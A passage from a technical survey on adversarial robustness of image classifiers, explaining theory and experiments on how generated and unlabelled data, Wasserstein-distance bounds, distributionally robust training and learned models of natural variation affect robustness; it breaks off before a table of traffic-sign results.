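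Greater robustness to the kind of changes used in training doesn't necessarily carry over to other kinds. The smaller network that Wang and colleagues trained on 20 million pictures scores 67.31 per cent within the 8/255 limit and 70.25 per cent against the $\ell_2$ attacker. The larger one, trained on 50 million, scores more than three points higher within the limit but half a point lower against the $\ell_2$ attacker. Alignment with the diffusion model seems to generalise better. On ImageNet with generated pictures, the two networks gained 0.65 and 2.08 points from it within the limit, and 5.06 and 4.10 points against $\ell_2$ changes, which neither had trained on.

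Changes in a picture's appearance are a harder test because they may exceed any small limit on changes in brightness. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) covers six kinds, including random noise, geometric masks that hide parts of the picture, blur and similar corruptions, and objects drawn in other styles. Further training on adversarial examples helped one common type of network with changes in structure but not with changes in colour. This fits how PGD works, since it alters thousands of values separately by tiny amounts and never shifts a whole picture towards red. Training against whole new distributions of pictures needs a different kind of generator.

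Robust classifiers now lose little ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. In 2020 the best one trained without added data was more than nine points less accurate on unchanged pictures than the ordinarily trained network on RobustBench. The record classifier of 2024 was about one point less accurate than that network, and the transformer of Huang and colleagues is slightly more accurate. The comparison somewhat favours the robust classifiers, since the ordinary network is smaller and was not trained on generated pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100 per cent, which leaves a gap of roughly five points. On CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of small photographs but 100 classes, the leading classifier on RobustBench labels 75.22 per cent of the unchanged pictures correctly, and 42.66 per cent under attack.

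## Why generated samples help, and a bound on what carries over to real data

Generated images added about ten points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, even though the diffusion model that produced them was trained only on the classifier's own 50,000 training images. To study this puzzle, some theorists have worked out how many examples a robust classifier needs and how many of those need labels, while others have bounded how much robustness a classifier can lose between generated and real data.

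### How many examples robustness takes

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a model simple enough to solve. An input is a list of $d$ numbers and belongs to class $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points, one centred on $\theta^*$ and the other on $-\theta^*$:

$$x = y\,\theta^{*} + \sigma z,\qquad z\sim N(0,I_d),\qquad \|\theta^*\|_2=\sqrt d,\qquad \sigma \le c\,d^{1/4}$$

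Here $y$ is the label, $z$ is random noise, $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise and $c$ is a constant. Given its length, $\theta^*$ has entries with a typical size of 1. The classifier multiplies each training input by its label, averages the results to get the weights $\hat w$, and labels a new input $x$ by the sign of $\hat w\cdot x$.

One training example is enough for this classifier to reach an error of at most 1 per cent, with high probability. If an attacker may change every number in the input by up to $\varepsilon$, the classifier needs a number of examples proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ to reach the same error under attack (for $\varepsilon$ between a very small minimum and 1/4). A better algorithm would hardly reduce this number, because Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, every learning algorithm has an expected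 error under attack of almost one half, about the same as always giving the same answer.

To illustrate the gap, suppose an input has 100 million entries, every entry of $\theta^*$ is 1, $\sigma$ is 50 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.25. After one training example, each weight is the correct value 1 plus an error of typically 50. On an unchanged input of class $+1$, these errors mostly cancel because they are unrelated to the noise in the new input. The score averages 100 million with a standard deviation of about 25 million, so the classifier is wrong about three times in 100,000. But an attacker can make the errors add up by lowering every entry with a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and raising every entry with a negative weight by the same amount. This lowers the score by about a billion, and the classifier is wrong practically every time. With 400 training examples, the typical error in a weight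 falls to 2.5. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 54 million, and nearly every input keeps its correct label.

The size of the gap depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed inputs whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each entry to $+1$ or $-1$ does not. This fits their experiments with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are nearly pure black and white, where adversarial training reached about 90 per cent robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the same kind of training fitted the training pictures fully but reached only 47 per cent on the test pictures. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that a larger training set can widen the gap between a robust classifier and an ordinary one.

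### Unlabelled inputs

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that the additional examples in the two-cloud model do not need labels. Their method, self-training, first trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples. That classifier then labels a large set of unlabelled inputs, and the final classifier learns from these pseudo-labels.

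In their version of the model, $n_0$ labelled examples are enough for an ordinary error of at most one third. If all the examples have labels, $n_0 \cdot 4\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ of them are enough to reduce the error under attack to 0.1 per cent. Self-training reaches the same error with only $n_0$ labelled examples and $n_0 \cdot 288\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ unlabelled inputs. The proof therefore uses 72 times as many inputs for self-training, but the number of labels no longer grows with the dimension $d$.

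A robust classifier can learn from pseudo-labels even when a third of them are wrong. Multiplying each input by its pseudo-label and averaging then gives about $\tfrac23\theta^*-\tfrac13\theta^*$, or $\tfrac13\theta^*$, plus noise that shrinks as inputs accumulate. The result is a third as long as $\theta^*$ but points in the same direction, and only the direction affects the labels. Such errors can do more harm on real data. If a pseudo-labeller calls every white cat a dog, for example, adding more pictures of white cats will reinforce the mistake.

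Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, reached a similar conclusion at the same time by splitting the robust error into two parts. A classifier fails under attack only if it was already wrong, or if some allowed change alters its output:

$$\Pr[\text{error under attack}] \;\le\; \Pr[h(x)\neq y]\;+\;\Pr[\,h(x+\delta)\neq h(x)\text{ for some }\delta\in S\,]$$

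The second part contains no label, so a developer can reduce it with unlabelled inputs. TRADES has the same structure, and Carmon and colleagues used it for the second stage of their method.

On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, adding 531,000 pictures with their labels removed raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points over training on the 73,000 labelled pictures alone. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point. Perturbing the pictures during training was still essential. On CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled photographs, ordinary self-training gave an accuracy of 96.4 per cent on unchanged pictures and 0 per cent under attack, while self-training with adversarial training in the second stage gave 89.7 and 62.5 per cent.

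Irrelevant inputs increase the amount of unlabelled data needed. Carmon and colleagues considered unlabelled data in which only a share $\alpha$ comes from the two clouds and the rest is noise. The required number of relevant inputs then grows by a factor of $1/\alpha$. If one input in ten is relevant, the developer needs ten times as many relevant inputs, and so a hundred times as many inputs in total.

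### A generator with no new data

The 500,000 photographs contained information that the training set lacked. A generator trained only on that set has no outside information, but its pictures can still help. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) found a small gain even from unrealistic pictures drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Rebuffi and colleagues list three conditions that are together sufficient for generated pictures to help: the classifier that labels them is accurate, the generator seldom produces pictures that fool this classifier, and it produces realistic pictures often enough.

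Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?*, offer an explanation of where the benefit comes from in linear and logistic regression. They divide the final classifier's excess error under attack into error from mistakes in the pseudo-labels, error from differences between generated and real inputs, and a cross term.

In ordinary training, pseudo-labels from a classifier teach the next classifier nothing. With unlimited generated inputs, the second classifier simply reproduces the first one's parameters, errors included. Adversarial training differs because the best robust classifier depends on two things, the labelling rule and the distribution of the inputs. In linear regression with normally distributed inputs, for example, the best ordinary parameters $\theta_0$ and the best robust parameters $\theta_\varepsilon$ are related by

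$$\theta_\varepsilon = (I+\lambda_\varepsilon\Sigma^{-1})^{-1}\,\theta_0$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together, and $\lambda_\varepsilon$ is a positive number that depends on the strength of the attack. Suppose the features are independent and $\lambda_\varepsilon=1$. A feature with a variance of 4 keeps 80 per cent of its weight, and a feature with a variance of 0.25 keeps 20 per cent. An attacker can shift both by the same amount, but the shift is large compared with the natural variation of the second feature. To find these percentages, a learner needs to know $\Sigma$, and it can estimate $\Sigma$ without any labels.

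A generator trained on the same data can still supply a better estimate of $\Sigma$ if its design contains a correct assumption. Xing and colleagues give the example of features in a sequence, where those far apart are almost unrelated. A generator built on this assumption estimates $\Sigma$ more accurately than the raw sample does, and plain adversarial training has no obvious way to use the same knowledge. In that case the error due to the generator becomes negligible as the number of generated inputs grows. Diffusion models presumably benefit in a similar way. Their networks suit images, in which neighbouring pixels are related and shapes recur in different places, so they may capture regularities in 50,000 photographs that a classifier trained only to predict ten labels would miss. However, this extends a result about regression to diffusion models, and most of Xing and colleagues' theorems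 also assume a generator that is independent of the training data.

When the generator is poor, the theory predicts that error follows a U-shaped curve as generated inputs are added. A few reduce the random error, but many pull the classifier towards the wrong distribution. Giving generated inputs less weight corrects this, and with the best weight, adding more always helps. Xing and colleagues tested this with 1,000 labelled pictures of airplanes and cars. Half of the extra pictures also showed airplanes or cars, and half showed other things. With equal weights, going from 200 to 2,000 extra pictures lowered robust accuracy from 78.5 to 76.1 per cent, though a drop this small could be chance. With the best weight, 2,000 extra pictures gave 79.6 per cent. With 18,000 extra pictures, robust accuracy was 86.2 per cent with equal weights and 87.5 per cent with the best weight.

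Later work has moved closer to real networks. *Adversarial Training with Generated Data in High-Dimensional Regression* (2023) analyses linear regression and finds that the two-stage method beat adversarial training on the labelled data alone when there were many features per labelled example. A penalty on large weights belongs in the first, ordinary stage, since adding a second one in the adversarial stage hardly helped. Xing (2025), in *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression*, extends the analysis to two-layer neural networks, which are still far simpler than the networks that hold the CIFAR-10 records, and finds that they predict about as well as a linear model with a particular penalty of this kind.

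Other recent theory concerns ordinary accuracy. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) derives a best ratio of synthetic to real data, with error following a U-shaped curve around it. The bound in *Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) improves when generated examples lie close to real ones, and when the classifier's behaviour changes little near examples of either kind.

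Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, trained four types of generator on only the classifier's own training data, for six image datasets. Adding the generated images sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it. They point out that the gain can never exceed the excess error of the classifier trained on real data alone, which is the difference between its error and the lowest error its type of classifier can reach. On the CIFAR datasets, the most accurate type of classifier gained the least. Cropping, flipping and otherwise altering the real images also achieved most of the largest gains, without a generator. The same limit may explain why generated images improve robust accuracy more than ordinary accuracy. An ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 has only a few percentage points left to gain, while a robust one trained on the 50,000 real images alone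 has dozens.

### The proxy-distribution theorem

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, consider a classifier trained on samples from a proxy distribution $\tilde D$, such as the output of a diffusion model, and then used on the real distribution $D$. Its robustness on $D$ is at least its robustness on the training samples minus two penalties. The first, the generalisation penalty, is the difference in robustness between the training samples and fresh samples from $\tilde D$. The second, the distribution-shift penalty, is the difference between $\tilde D$ and $D$.

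With 50,000 real photographs there is no shift, but the generalisation penalty is very large, as robust overfitting shows. With many millions of generated pictures, the generalisation penalty should be small, leaving mostly the shift.

The theorem bounds the shift penalty. It measures robustness by the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier $h$ gets wrong:

$$\mathrm{Rob}_d(h,D)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{x':\,h(x')\neq y} d(x,x')\Big]$$

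The function $d$ is any distance between inputs, such as the largest change to a single pixel value. An input the classifier already gets wrong counts as 0.

The difference between the distributions is the conditional Wasserstein distance. Imagine pairing every real input with a generated input of the same class, in such a way that the pairs use up both distributions exactly. Among all such pairings, take the one with the smallest average distance within pairs:

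$$\mathrm{cwd}_d(D,\tilde D)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\inf_{J}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde x)\sim J}\,d(x,\tilde x)\Big]$$

Here $J$ ranges over the possible pairings within class $y$. If each class is equally common in both distributions, then for every classifier $h$

$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}_d(h,D)-\mathrm{Rob}_d(h,\tilde D)\big|\;\le\;\mathrm{cwd}_d(D,\tilde D)$$

The proof is short. Let $r(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest error, and pair $x$ with a generated input $\tilde x$ of the same class. Anyone starting at $x$ can reach an error by going to $\tilde x$ first and then to the error nearest to $\tilde x$, so

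$$r(x)\;\le\; d(x,\tilde x)+r(\tilde x)$$

Averaging over the best pairing gives $\mathrm{Rob}_d(h,D)\le \mathrm{cwd}_d(D,\tilde D)+\mathrm{Rob}_d(h,\tilde D)$. Swapping $x$ and $\tilde x$ in the argument gives the same inequality with $D$ and $\tilde D$ swapped. The proof does not depend on how the classifier works or how it was trained.

A one-dimensional classifier that labels positive numbers "dog" and negative numbers "cat" illustrates the bound. The generated dogs lie at 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, and the generated cats at −0.6, −1.0 and −1.4, so the average distance to an error is 1.0. If each generated input is 0.3 away from its real counterpart, the theorem guarantees an average of at least 0.7 on the real data. If all the real inputs lie 0.3 closer to zero, the dogs are at 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1, the cats mirror them, and the average is exactly 0.7. If all the real inputs lie 0.3 further to the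 right, each dog is 0.3 further from an error and each cat 0.3 closer, so the average stays at 1.0. The bound describes the worst direction for a shift, and most shifts reduce the average less.

Sehwag and colleagues prove that, for any given classifier, moving every input part of the way towards its nearest error produces a shift that reaches the bound. It is an open question whether some training method always does better than the bound. They also show that if a share $p$ of the data is real, the bound shrinks to $(1-p)$ times the distance. In the example, using equal amounts of real and generated data would lower the bound from 0.3 to 0.15.

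They checked the theorem on artificial data with ten classes, each a bell-shaped cloud in 128 dimensions, for which a version of the Wasserstein distance has an exact formula. They trained a small network robustly, shifted and reshaped the clouds, and measured average robustness again. The change stayed below the bound each time. Because the theorem is proved, such a test can mainly show how loose the bound is, and the formula gives a somewhat larger distance than the one in the theorem. We can also learn little from the test about photographs, for which the true distance is unknown.

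### Ranking generators with ARC

The conditional Wasserstein distance is very hard to estimate from samples, so developers can't easily choose the generator with the smallest one. Two random samples of real photographs contain hardly any near-copies of each other, so even the best pairing between them has a large average distance, although both come from the same distribution.

Training a network to tell real pictures from generated ones doesn't solve the problem. Sehwag and colleagues found that a standard network could do this with 98.3 to 99.9 per cent accuracy for all seven generators they tried. By that measure every generator is nearly as bad as possible, including the diffusion model whose pictures work best for training. Bounds that use total variation distance, such as Kua and Song's, have the same problem. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that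 do not overlap, and an accuracy of 98.3 per cent implies a value of at least about 0.97. The distance doesn't depend on how far apart the pictures are, so an invisible but systematic difference counts as much as an obvious one.

Sehwag and colleagues therefore let an attacker perturb the pictures before the network judges them. If tiny perturbations are enough to make real and generated pictures indistinguishable, the two distributions are close. Let $\mathrm{Racc}^*_\varepsilon$ be the accuracy of the best possible discriminator when the attacker may move each picture by up to $\varepsilon$. The measure, called ARC, is the area between the accuracy curve and the 50 per cent that guessing would achieve:

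$$\mathrm{ARC}(D,\tilde D)=\int_0^\infty\Big(\mathrm{Racc}^*_\varepsilon(D,\tilde D)-\tfrac12\Big)\,d\varepsilon$$

If all real inputs are at 0 and all generated ones at 0.3, the discriminator is always right until $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.15, when the attacker can move both to the same point. The area, ARC, is $0.15\times0.5=0.075$, and four times that is 0.3, the distance between the real and generated inputs. In general, the conditional Wasserstein distance is at least four times ARC.

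The inequality runs in the wrong direction for a guarantee. A large ARC proves that the distributions are far apart, while a small one does not prove that they are close. In practice the discriminator is also a trained network that may fall short of the best possible one, which makes the measured ARC too small. Its value therefore has to come from experiments. Sehwag and colleagues trained the same network adversarially on a million pictures from each generator, with no real pictures, and tested it on CIFAR-10:

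| Source of training pictures | Robust accuracy on real test pictures | FID (lower is better) | ARC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real photographs | 48.7% | – | – |
| DDPM (diffusion model) | 53.1% | 3.17 | 0.06 |
| StyleGAN | 45.0% | 2.92 | 0.32 |
| WGAN-ALP | 43.5% | 12.96 | 1.09 |
| E2GAN | 39.6% | 11.26 | 1.19 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 33.7% | 4.30 | 1.30 |
| NDA | 33.4% | 12.61 | 1.43 |
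| DiffBigGAN | 32.4% | 4.61 | 1.55 |

ARC ranks all seven generative models in the right order. FID ranks StyleGAN first and places DiffBigGAN, the worst of the seven, above WGAN-ALP. Two other common scores, one of which measures the distance from each generated image to its nearest real one, did no better than FID. Computing FID with a network trained on CIFAR-10 did not correct its ranking either.

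FID compares statistics of features extracted by an ordinary image classifier. A GAN can match these statistics with convincing images that lack variety, and the features need not reflect pixel distances, which matter for small perturbations. FID can still be informative within a single generator, as it was for the diffusion model of Wang and colleagues.

Differences in labelling may explain part of the ranking. The three worst generators all produce pictures for a requested class, which is used as the label, whereas a classifier with 99 per cent accuracy labelled the output of DDPM, WGAN-ALP and E2GAN after generation. If the worst three often produced pictures of the wrong class, those pictures would have done harm for a reason that ARC does not measure, because it ignores labels. ARC is also less good at predicting ordinary accuracy, which was 91.2 per cent with StyleGAN's pictures and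 92.7 per cent with E2GAN's.

When Sehwag and colleagues added generated images to real ones, the results depended heavily on the generator. With a large network, ten million StyleGAN images lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 53.1 to 52.5 per cent, while ten million diffusion images raised it to 60.6. Diffusion images also added 3.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.2 on a set of celebrity faces. They added only 0.3 points on a reduced-size version of ImageNet, perhaps because only 400,000 were added to 1.2 million real photographs.

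The gains also appear in a measure of robustness that does not depend on any particular attack. Sehwag and colleagues used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. This allows a statistical proof, for each picture, that no change up to a certain size alters the result. Generated pictures raised the share of test pictures with a correct and proven label from 58.6 to 66.2 per cent. An earlier classifier that used 500,000 extra real pictures reached 63.8 per cent.

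The robust discriminator can also be used to select individual images. Out of fifteen million generated images, keeping the ten million that were hardest for it to distinguish from real ones raised robust accuracy by a further 0.2 to 0.5 points on average.

### Conditions on the bound

The theorem requires the real and generated data to have the same class proportions because otherwise pairing within classes leaves part of each distribution unmatched. A developer who knows the real proportions can usually match them by generating more of one class or by reweighting.

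The theorem still holds when generated samples have wrong labels, but those labels increase the distance. The distance must pair a generated dog labeled "cat" with a real cat, which may be far from it. The definition of robustness also assumes that perturbations never change the true label, so if one does, a classifier that correctly changes its answer is counted as wrong.

A more serious limitation is that both sides of the inequality are averages. An average distance of 1.0 could mean that half the inputs are at 1.95 and half at 0.05, and an attacker who can move inputs by 0.1 would succeed on the second half. Likewise, a shift of 0.3 in conditional Wasserstein distance might mean that every input moves by 0.3, or that one in ten moves by 3 and the others stay where they are.

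The same pairing also gives a weak bound on robust accuracy. At most a share $\mathrm{cwd}/t$ of the pairs can be further apart than $t$, so robust accuracy on real data against changes of size $\varepsilon$ is at least the robust accuracy on generated data against changes of size $\varepsilon+t$, minus $\mathrm{cwd}/t$. If $\mathrm{cwd}=0.3$, limiting the loss to ten points requires $t=3$, so the classifier would have to withstand changes of size $\varepsilon+3$ on the generated data, an increase of ten times the average shift.

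Averages are especially uninformative about rare inputs. Suppose a generator never produces a kind of input that makes up 1 per cent of the real data, and that these inputs lie at a distance of 10 from the nearest generated ones. Leaving them out adds only about 0.1 to the conditional Wasserstein distance, yet the classifier could be wrong on every one of them. A small distance therefore doesn't prove that the generator covers every kind of real input. Guarantees that hold over a whole set of nearby distributions use the same kind of distance, so they have some of the same problems.

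### Upper limits on robustness

The theorem of Sehwag and colleagues says how much robustness survives, but not how much is possible in the first place. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, derived an upper limit for data that come from a smooth generative model. Such a model draws a list $z$ of $d$ random numbers from a normal distribution and turns it into a picture $g(z)$. It is smooth if a small step in $z$ changes the picture only a little. In the simplest case, a step of length $t$ changes the picture by at most $Lt$ for some constant $L$. If the classifier assigns no class to more than half of the pictures, the distance $r(x)$ to the nearest picture with a different label satisfies

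$$\Pr[\,r(x)\le\eta\,]\;\ge\;1-\sqrt{\pi/2}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}$$

For $\eta=2L$ the right-hand side is 0.83, so at least 83 per cent of the pictures change class within a distance of $2L$.

The reason is that when $z$ is normally distributed, any classifier that divides its space into two equally likely halves leaves at least 95 per cent of the points within a distance of 2 from the opposite half. A typical $z$ has a length of about $\sqrt d$. If the pictures are scaled to have the same typical length and $L=1$, a change of 2 is 20 per cent of a picture's length when $d=100$ and only 2 per cent when $d=10{,}000$. With many random inputs and a smooth model, every useful classifier is therefore vulnerable to relatively small changes, even if it labels every picture correctly. The limit does not apply to a useless classifier that gives all pictures the same label.

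The limit also holds approximately if the generative model's distribution is only close to the real one. Fawzi and colleagues then add the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions to the limit on average robustness. Their proof pairs real inputs with generated ones, much as Sehwag and colleagues do, but carries over an upper bound instead of a lower bound.

For CIFAR-10, using a GAN with 100 random inputs, they calculated that for any classifier, at least a quarter of the pictures can be made to change class by altering them by no more than 10 per cent of their norm. This bound was not what limited classifiers in 2018, because the networks they tested were far below it. A quarter of the pictures changed class within 0.2 per cent for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and within 1.4 per cent for the best of three ordinary networks on SVHN, where the bound was 36 per cent.

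Whether real pictures meet the condition is disputed. Fawzi and colleagues note that the limit applies to any classifier, including human vision, so if small changes do not fool people, natural pictures cannot come from a model that is both smooth and high-dimensional. One possible explanation is that pictures of different classes are separate, with no gradual path between a cat and a truck. A generator that uses a different function for each class can represent this separation, and it is not smooth in the required sense. The invalid pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues found suggest that people may also be less robust than the argument supposes.

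Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, also consider it unclear whether the earlier impossibility results apply to natural images. They derived limits on robustness for data from generative models that take the class as an input. On two common image datasets, these limits were again far above what the best robust classifiers achieved. The size of the gap alone doesn't show whether training can be improved a lot or whether the generative models leave out what makes real images hard to classify robustly.

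## Training against every nearby distribution

The proxy-distribution theorem bounds how much robustness a trained classifier can lose when its data shift by a given distance. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) uses such a distance during training. The developer chooses the largest shift to guard against and trains the classifier on the worst distribution within that distance of the training data. If the deployment distribution is also within that distance, the average loss in use can't exceed the worst case in training, apart from sampling error.

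### The transport distance and the price of moving

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, worked out a way to do this for neural networks. They start from the cost of turning one labelled example into another:

$$c\big((x',y'),(x,y)\big)=\begin{cases}\|x'-x\|_2^2 & \text{if } y'=y\\ \infty & \text{if } y'\neq y\end{cases}$$

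The transport distance $W_c(P,D)$ is the smallest average squared distance between paired inputs, over all ways of pairing the examples of $P$ with those of $D$. As in the conditional Wasserstein distance, paired examples must share a label, but squaring the distances makes long moves count for more. Moving every input by 0.3 gives 0.09, while moving one in ten by 3 and leaving the rest in place gives 0.9, although the average move is the same.

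The training problem, with $\rho$ for the radius of the set, is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{P:\,W_c(P,D)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Mądry and colleagues limit how far each input can move. Here the limit applies to the total movement across all inputs, so the generator can leave most of them unchanged and move the most vulnerable ones a long way.

Nobody can search all the distributions within the radius directly. Sinha and colleagues therefore replace the budget with a price $\gamma$ per unit of cost, and define a new loss for each training example:

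$$\varphi_\gamma(\theta;x,y)=\max_{x'}\Big[L(\theta,x',y)-\gamma\,\|x'-x\|_2^2\Big]$$

The input moves to wherever the loss, minus the price of getting there, is highest. To see how this relates to the original problem, take any $P$ within the radius and its cheapest pairing with $D$. By the definition of $\varphi_\gamma$, the loss at $x'$ in each pair is at most $\varphi_\gamma(\theta;x,y)+\gamma\|x'-x\|_2^2$. Averaging over the pairs gives

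$$\mathbb{E}_P[L]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_D[\varphi_\gamma]+\gamma\,W_c(P,D)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_D[\varphi_\gamma]+\gamma\rho$$

This holds for every price, and a duality theorem shows that with the best price the right-hand side equals the worst loss within the radius. Sinha and colleagues fix the price and accept whatever radius results. The term $\gamma\rho$ doesn't depend on the classifier, so training only has to lower the average of $\varphi_\gamma$:

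1. Draw an example $(x,y)$ from the training data.
2. Starting at $x$, take 15 gradient steps that raise $L(\theta,x',y)-\gamma\|x'-x\|_2^2$.
3. Adjust $\theta$ to lower the loss on $(x',y)$, and repeat.

The main difference from PGD is that the procedure penalizes larger perturbations instead of setting a fixed limit on their size. It takes five to ten times as long as ordinary training.

Suppose a classifier receives a single number $x$ and assigns "dog" the probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$. The training data are two dogs, at 2.0 and 0.5, and the price is 0.5:

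| Start | Moves to | Loss before | Loss after | Squared move | Loss after, minus price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.87 | 0.127 | 0.144 | 0.018 | 0.135 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.474 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.568 |
| Average | | 0.301 | 0.419 | 0.134 | 0.352 |

The dog at 0.5 moves almost four times as far as the other because its loss rises faster. The average squared move, 0.134, is the radius that corresponds to this penalty. An attacker who had to move both dogs equally far, with the same average squared move, would raise the average loss only to 0.403.

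### The certificate

The calculation so far concerns the training examples. Sinha and colleagues extend it to the distribution $D$ from which those $n$ examples came. With probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, for all $\theta$, $\rho$ and $\gamma$ at once,

$$\max_{P:\,W_c(P,D)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[L]\;\le\;\gamma\rho\;+\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_\gamma(\theta;x_i,y_i)\;+\;\epsilon_n(t)$$

The left-hand side is the highest average loss on any distribution within the radius. The first term on the right is the penalty for shifting the distribution by the full radius, and the second is the average that training minimises. The last term allows for sampling error. It shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ but grows with the variety of classifiers the network could represent and with the confidence required ($t=3$ gives 95 per cent).

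In the example, the first two terms at the achieved radius are 0.067 and 0.352, which sum to the worst-case loss of 0.419. At a radius of 0.5 they sum to 0.602, which is still a valid bound, but a different penalty might give a lower one.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the last term can be too large to be useful for deep networks, and they omit it when they plot the certificate. They also give a version without this term, but it covers only distributions near a particular set of test examples. Both versions bound the average loss, which only weakly limits the error rate. With two classes, a misclassified input has a loss of at least 0.693, so an average loss of 0.419 would still allow 60 per cent of inputs to be misclassified.

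### Why the shifts must be small

The certificate requires the true maximum in $\varphi_\gamma$, and gradient steps are sure to find it only if there is a single peak. The loss must therefore be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most some constant $s$ per unit of distance. The penalty term curves downwards at a rate of $2\gamma$. If $2\gamma$ exceeds $s$, this outweighs any upward curve in the loss, so there is only one peak.

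For the dog classifier, $s$ is 0.25, so any penalty weight above 0.125 is high enough. At a weight of 0.1, the loss minus the penalty has two peaks for a dog at 2.4. Small gradient steps stop at the lower peak, at 1.45, where the value is 0.12. The higher peak is at −2.01, on the wrong side of the boundary, with a value of 0.19. A certificate computed with 0.12 would be too low to be a valid guarantee.

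A high penalty on moving data points keeps the moves short and the radius small, so the proof covers only small shifts. The proof also excludes networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common component whose output has a kink at zero, where the gradient jumps. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst change in such networks is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist. They use a smooth substitute for ReLUs instead.

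On MNIST's handwritten digits, their classifier reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on unchanged test pictures, and the single-peak condition held for 98 per cent of the training pictures. When they halved the penalty for altering the pictures, the condition failed for more than 10 per cent of them, and they describe the method in that range as a heuristic like any other. The method matched or beat PGD training against imperceptible attacks but did worse against large ones.

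### New domains from a single source

A change of camera or city is far larger than any change the certificate covers. In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) gave up the guarantee and used the same step to generate training data for such changes. They measured the distance between images in the network's last hidden layer, the numbers from which it computes its answer, instead of in pixels. Adding colour to a grey digit changes many pixels but ideally leaves these numbers almost the same, so the two images count as close.

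Training runs in rounds. The network trains briefly, then the method alters every picture to raise the loss, subject to the given penalty on changes. The altered copies join the dataset with their original labels. Later rounds can alter these copies again, so the changes accumulate. Four rounds turn 10,000 pictures into 50,000.

Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested on four other collections, from which the classifier had seen nothing. The right-hand column shows four rounds at a price of 0.01:

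| Test set | Accuracy, MNIST alone | Accuracy, with invented data |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| MNIST-M (digits on coloured backgrounds) | 54.8% | 59.8% |
| SYN (computer-generated digits) | 40.6% | 45.0% |
| USPS (other handwritten digits) | 78.9% | 77.5% |

The method gains four to six points, but the classifier still gets two out of three house numbers wrong. The table also slightly overstates the gains, because it reports the setting that did best on SVHN out of 44. On USPS, which closely resembles MNIST, all 44 settings scored below ordinary training, though often by less than the variation between runs. Volpi and colleagues attribute this to training for the worst case, which steers the classifier away from domains close to MNIST.

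The distance penalty is supposed to control how far the invented domains lie from the source, but changing it had little visible effect. With four rounds, penalties from 0.000001 to 10,000 all gave between 30.4 and 34.6 per cent accuracy on SVHN, with no clear trend. The number of rounds mattered more, since a single round with a penalty of 0.01 gave only 29.0 per cent.

In simulated street scenes, where the task was to label every pixel, the method helped whenever the training pictures showed a highway at night. On test pictures of a city at night, it raised the overlap between predicted and true regions from 13.9 to 24.8 per cent. When the training pictures showed a city in spring, the method did worse than ordinary training in nine of ten tests. A developer with data from only one source has no target data to check in advance whether the method will help.

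### Learning how pictures vary

If the developer knows what kind of change to expect, it is possible to learn that change from examples. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, replace the added perturbation $x+\delta$ with a model of natural variation, $G(x,\delta)$:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(\theta,\,G(x,\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

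For rotation, $G$ is a known formula and $\delta$ is the angle. No formula turns a sunny street into a snowy one, so Robey and colleagues train an image-translation network on two sets of pictures, one with snow and one without. The pictures need no labels, and the two sets need not show the same scenes. The network separates the content of a picture from its conditions and describes the conditions with eight numbers. These numbers are $\delta$, and changing them turns light snow into heavy snow.

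The main algorithm tries several random values of $\delta$ and trains on those with the highest loss. Robey and colleagues tested it on traffic signs with six levels of bad conditions, from 0 (none) to 5. They learned $G$ from unlabelled pictures at levels 0 and 2 and trained the classifier on labelled pictures at level 0. At level 5, the accuracies were:

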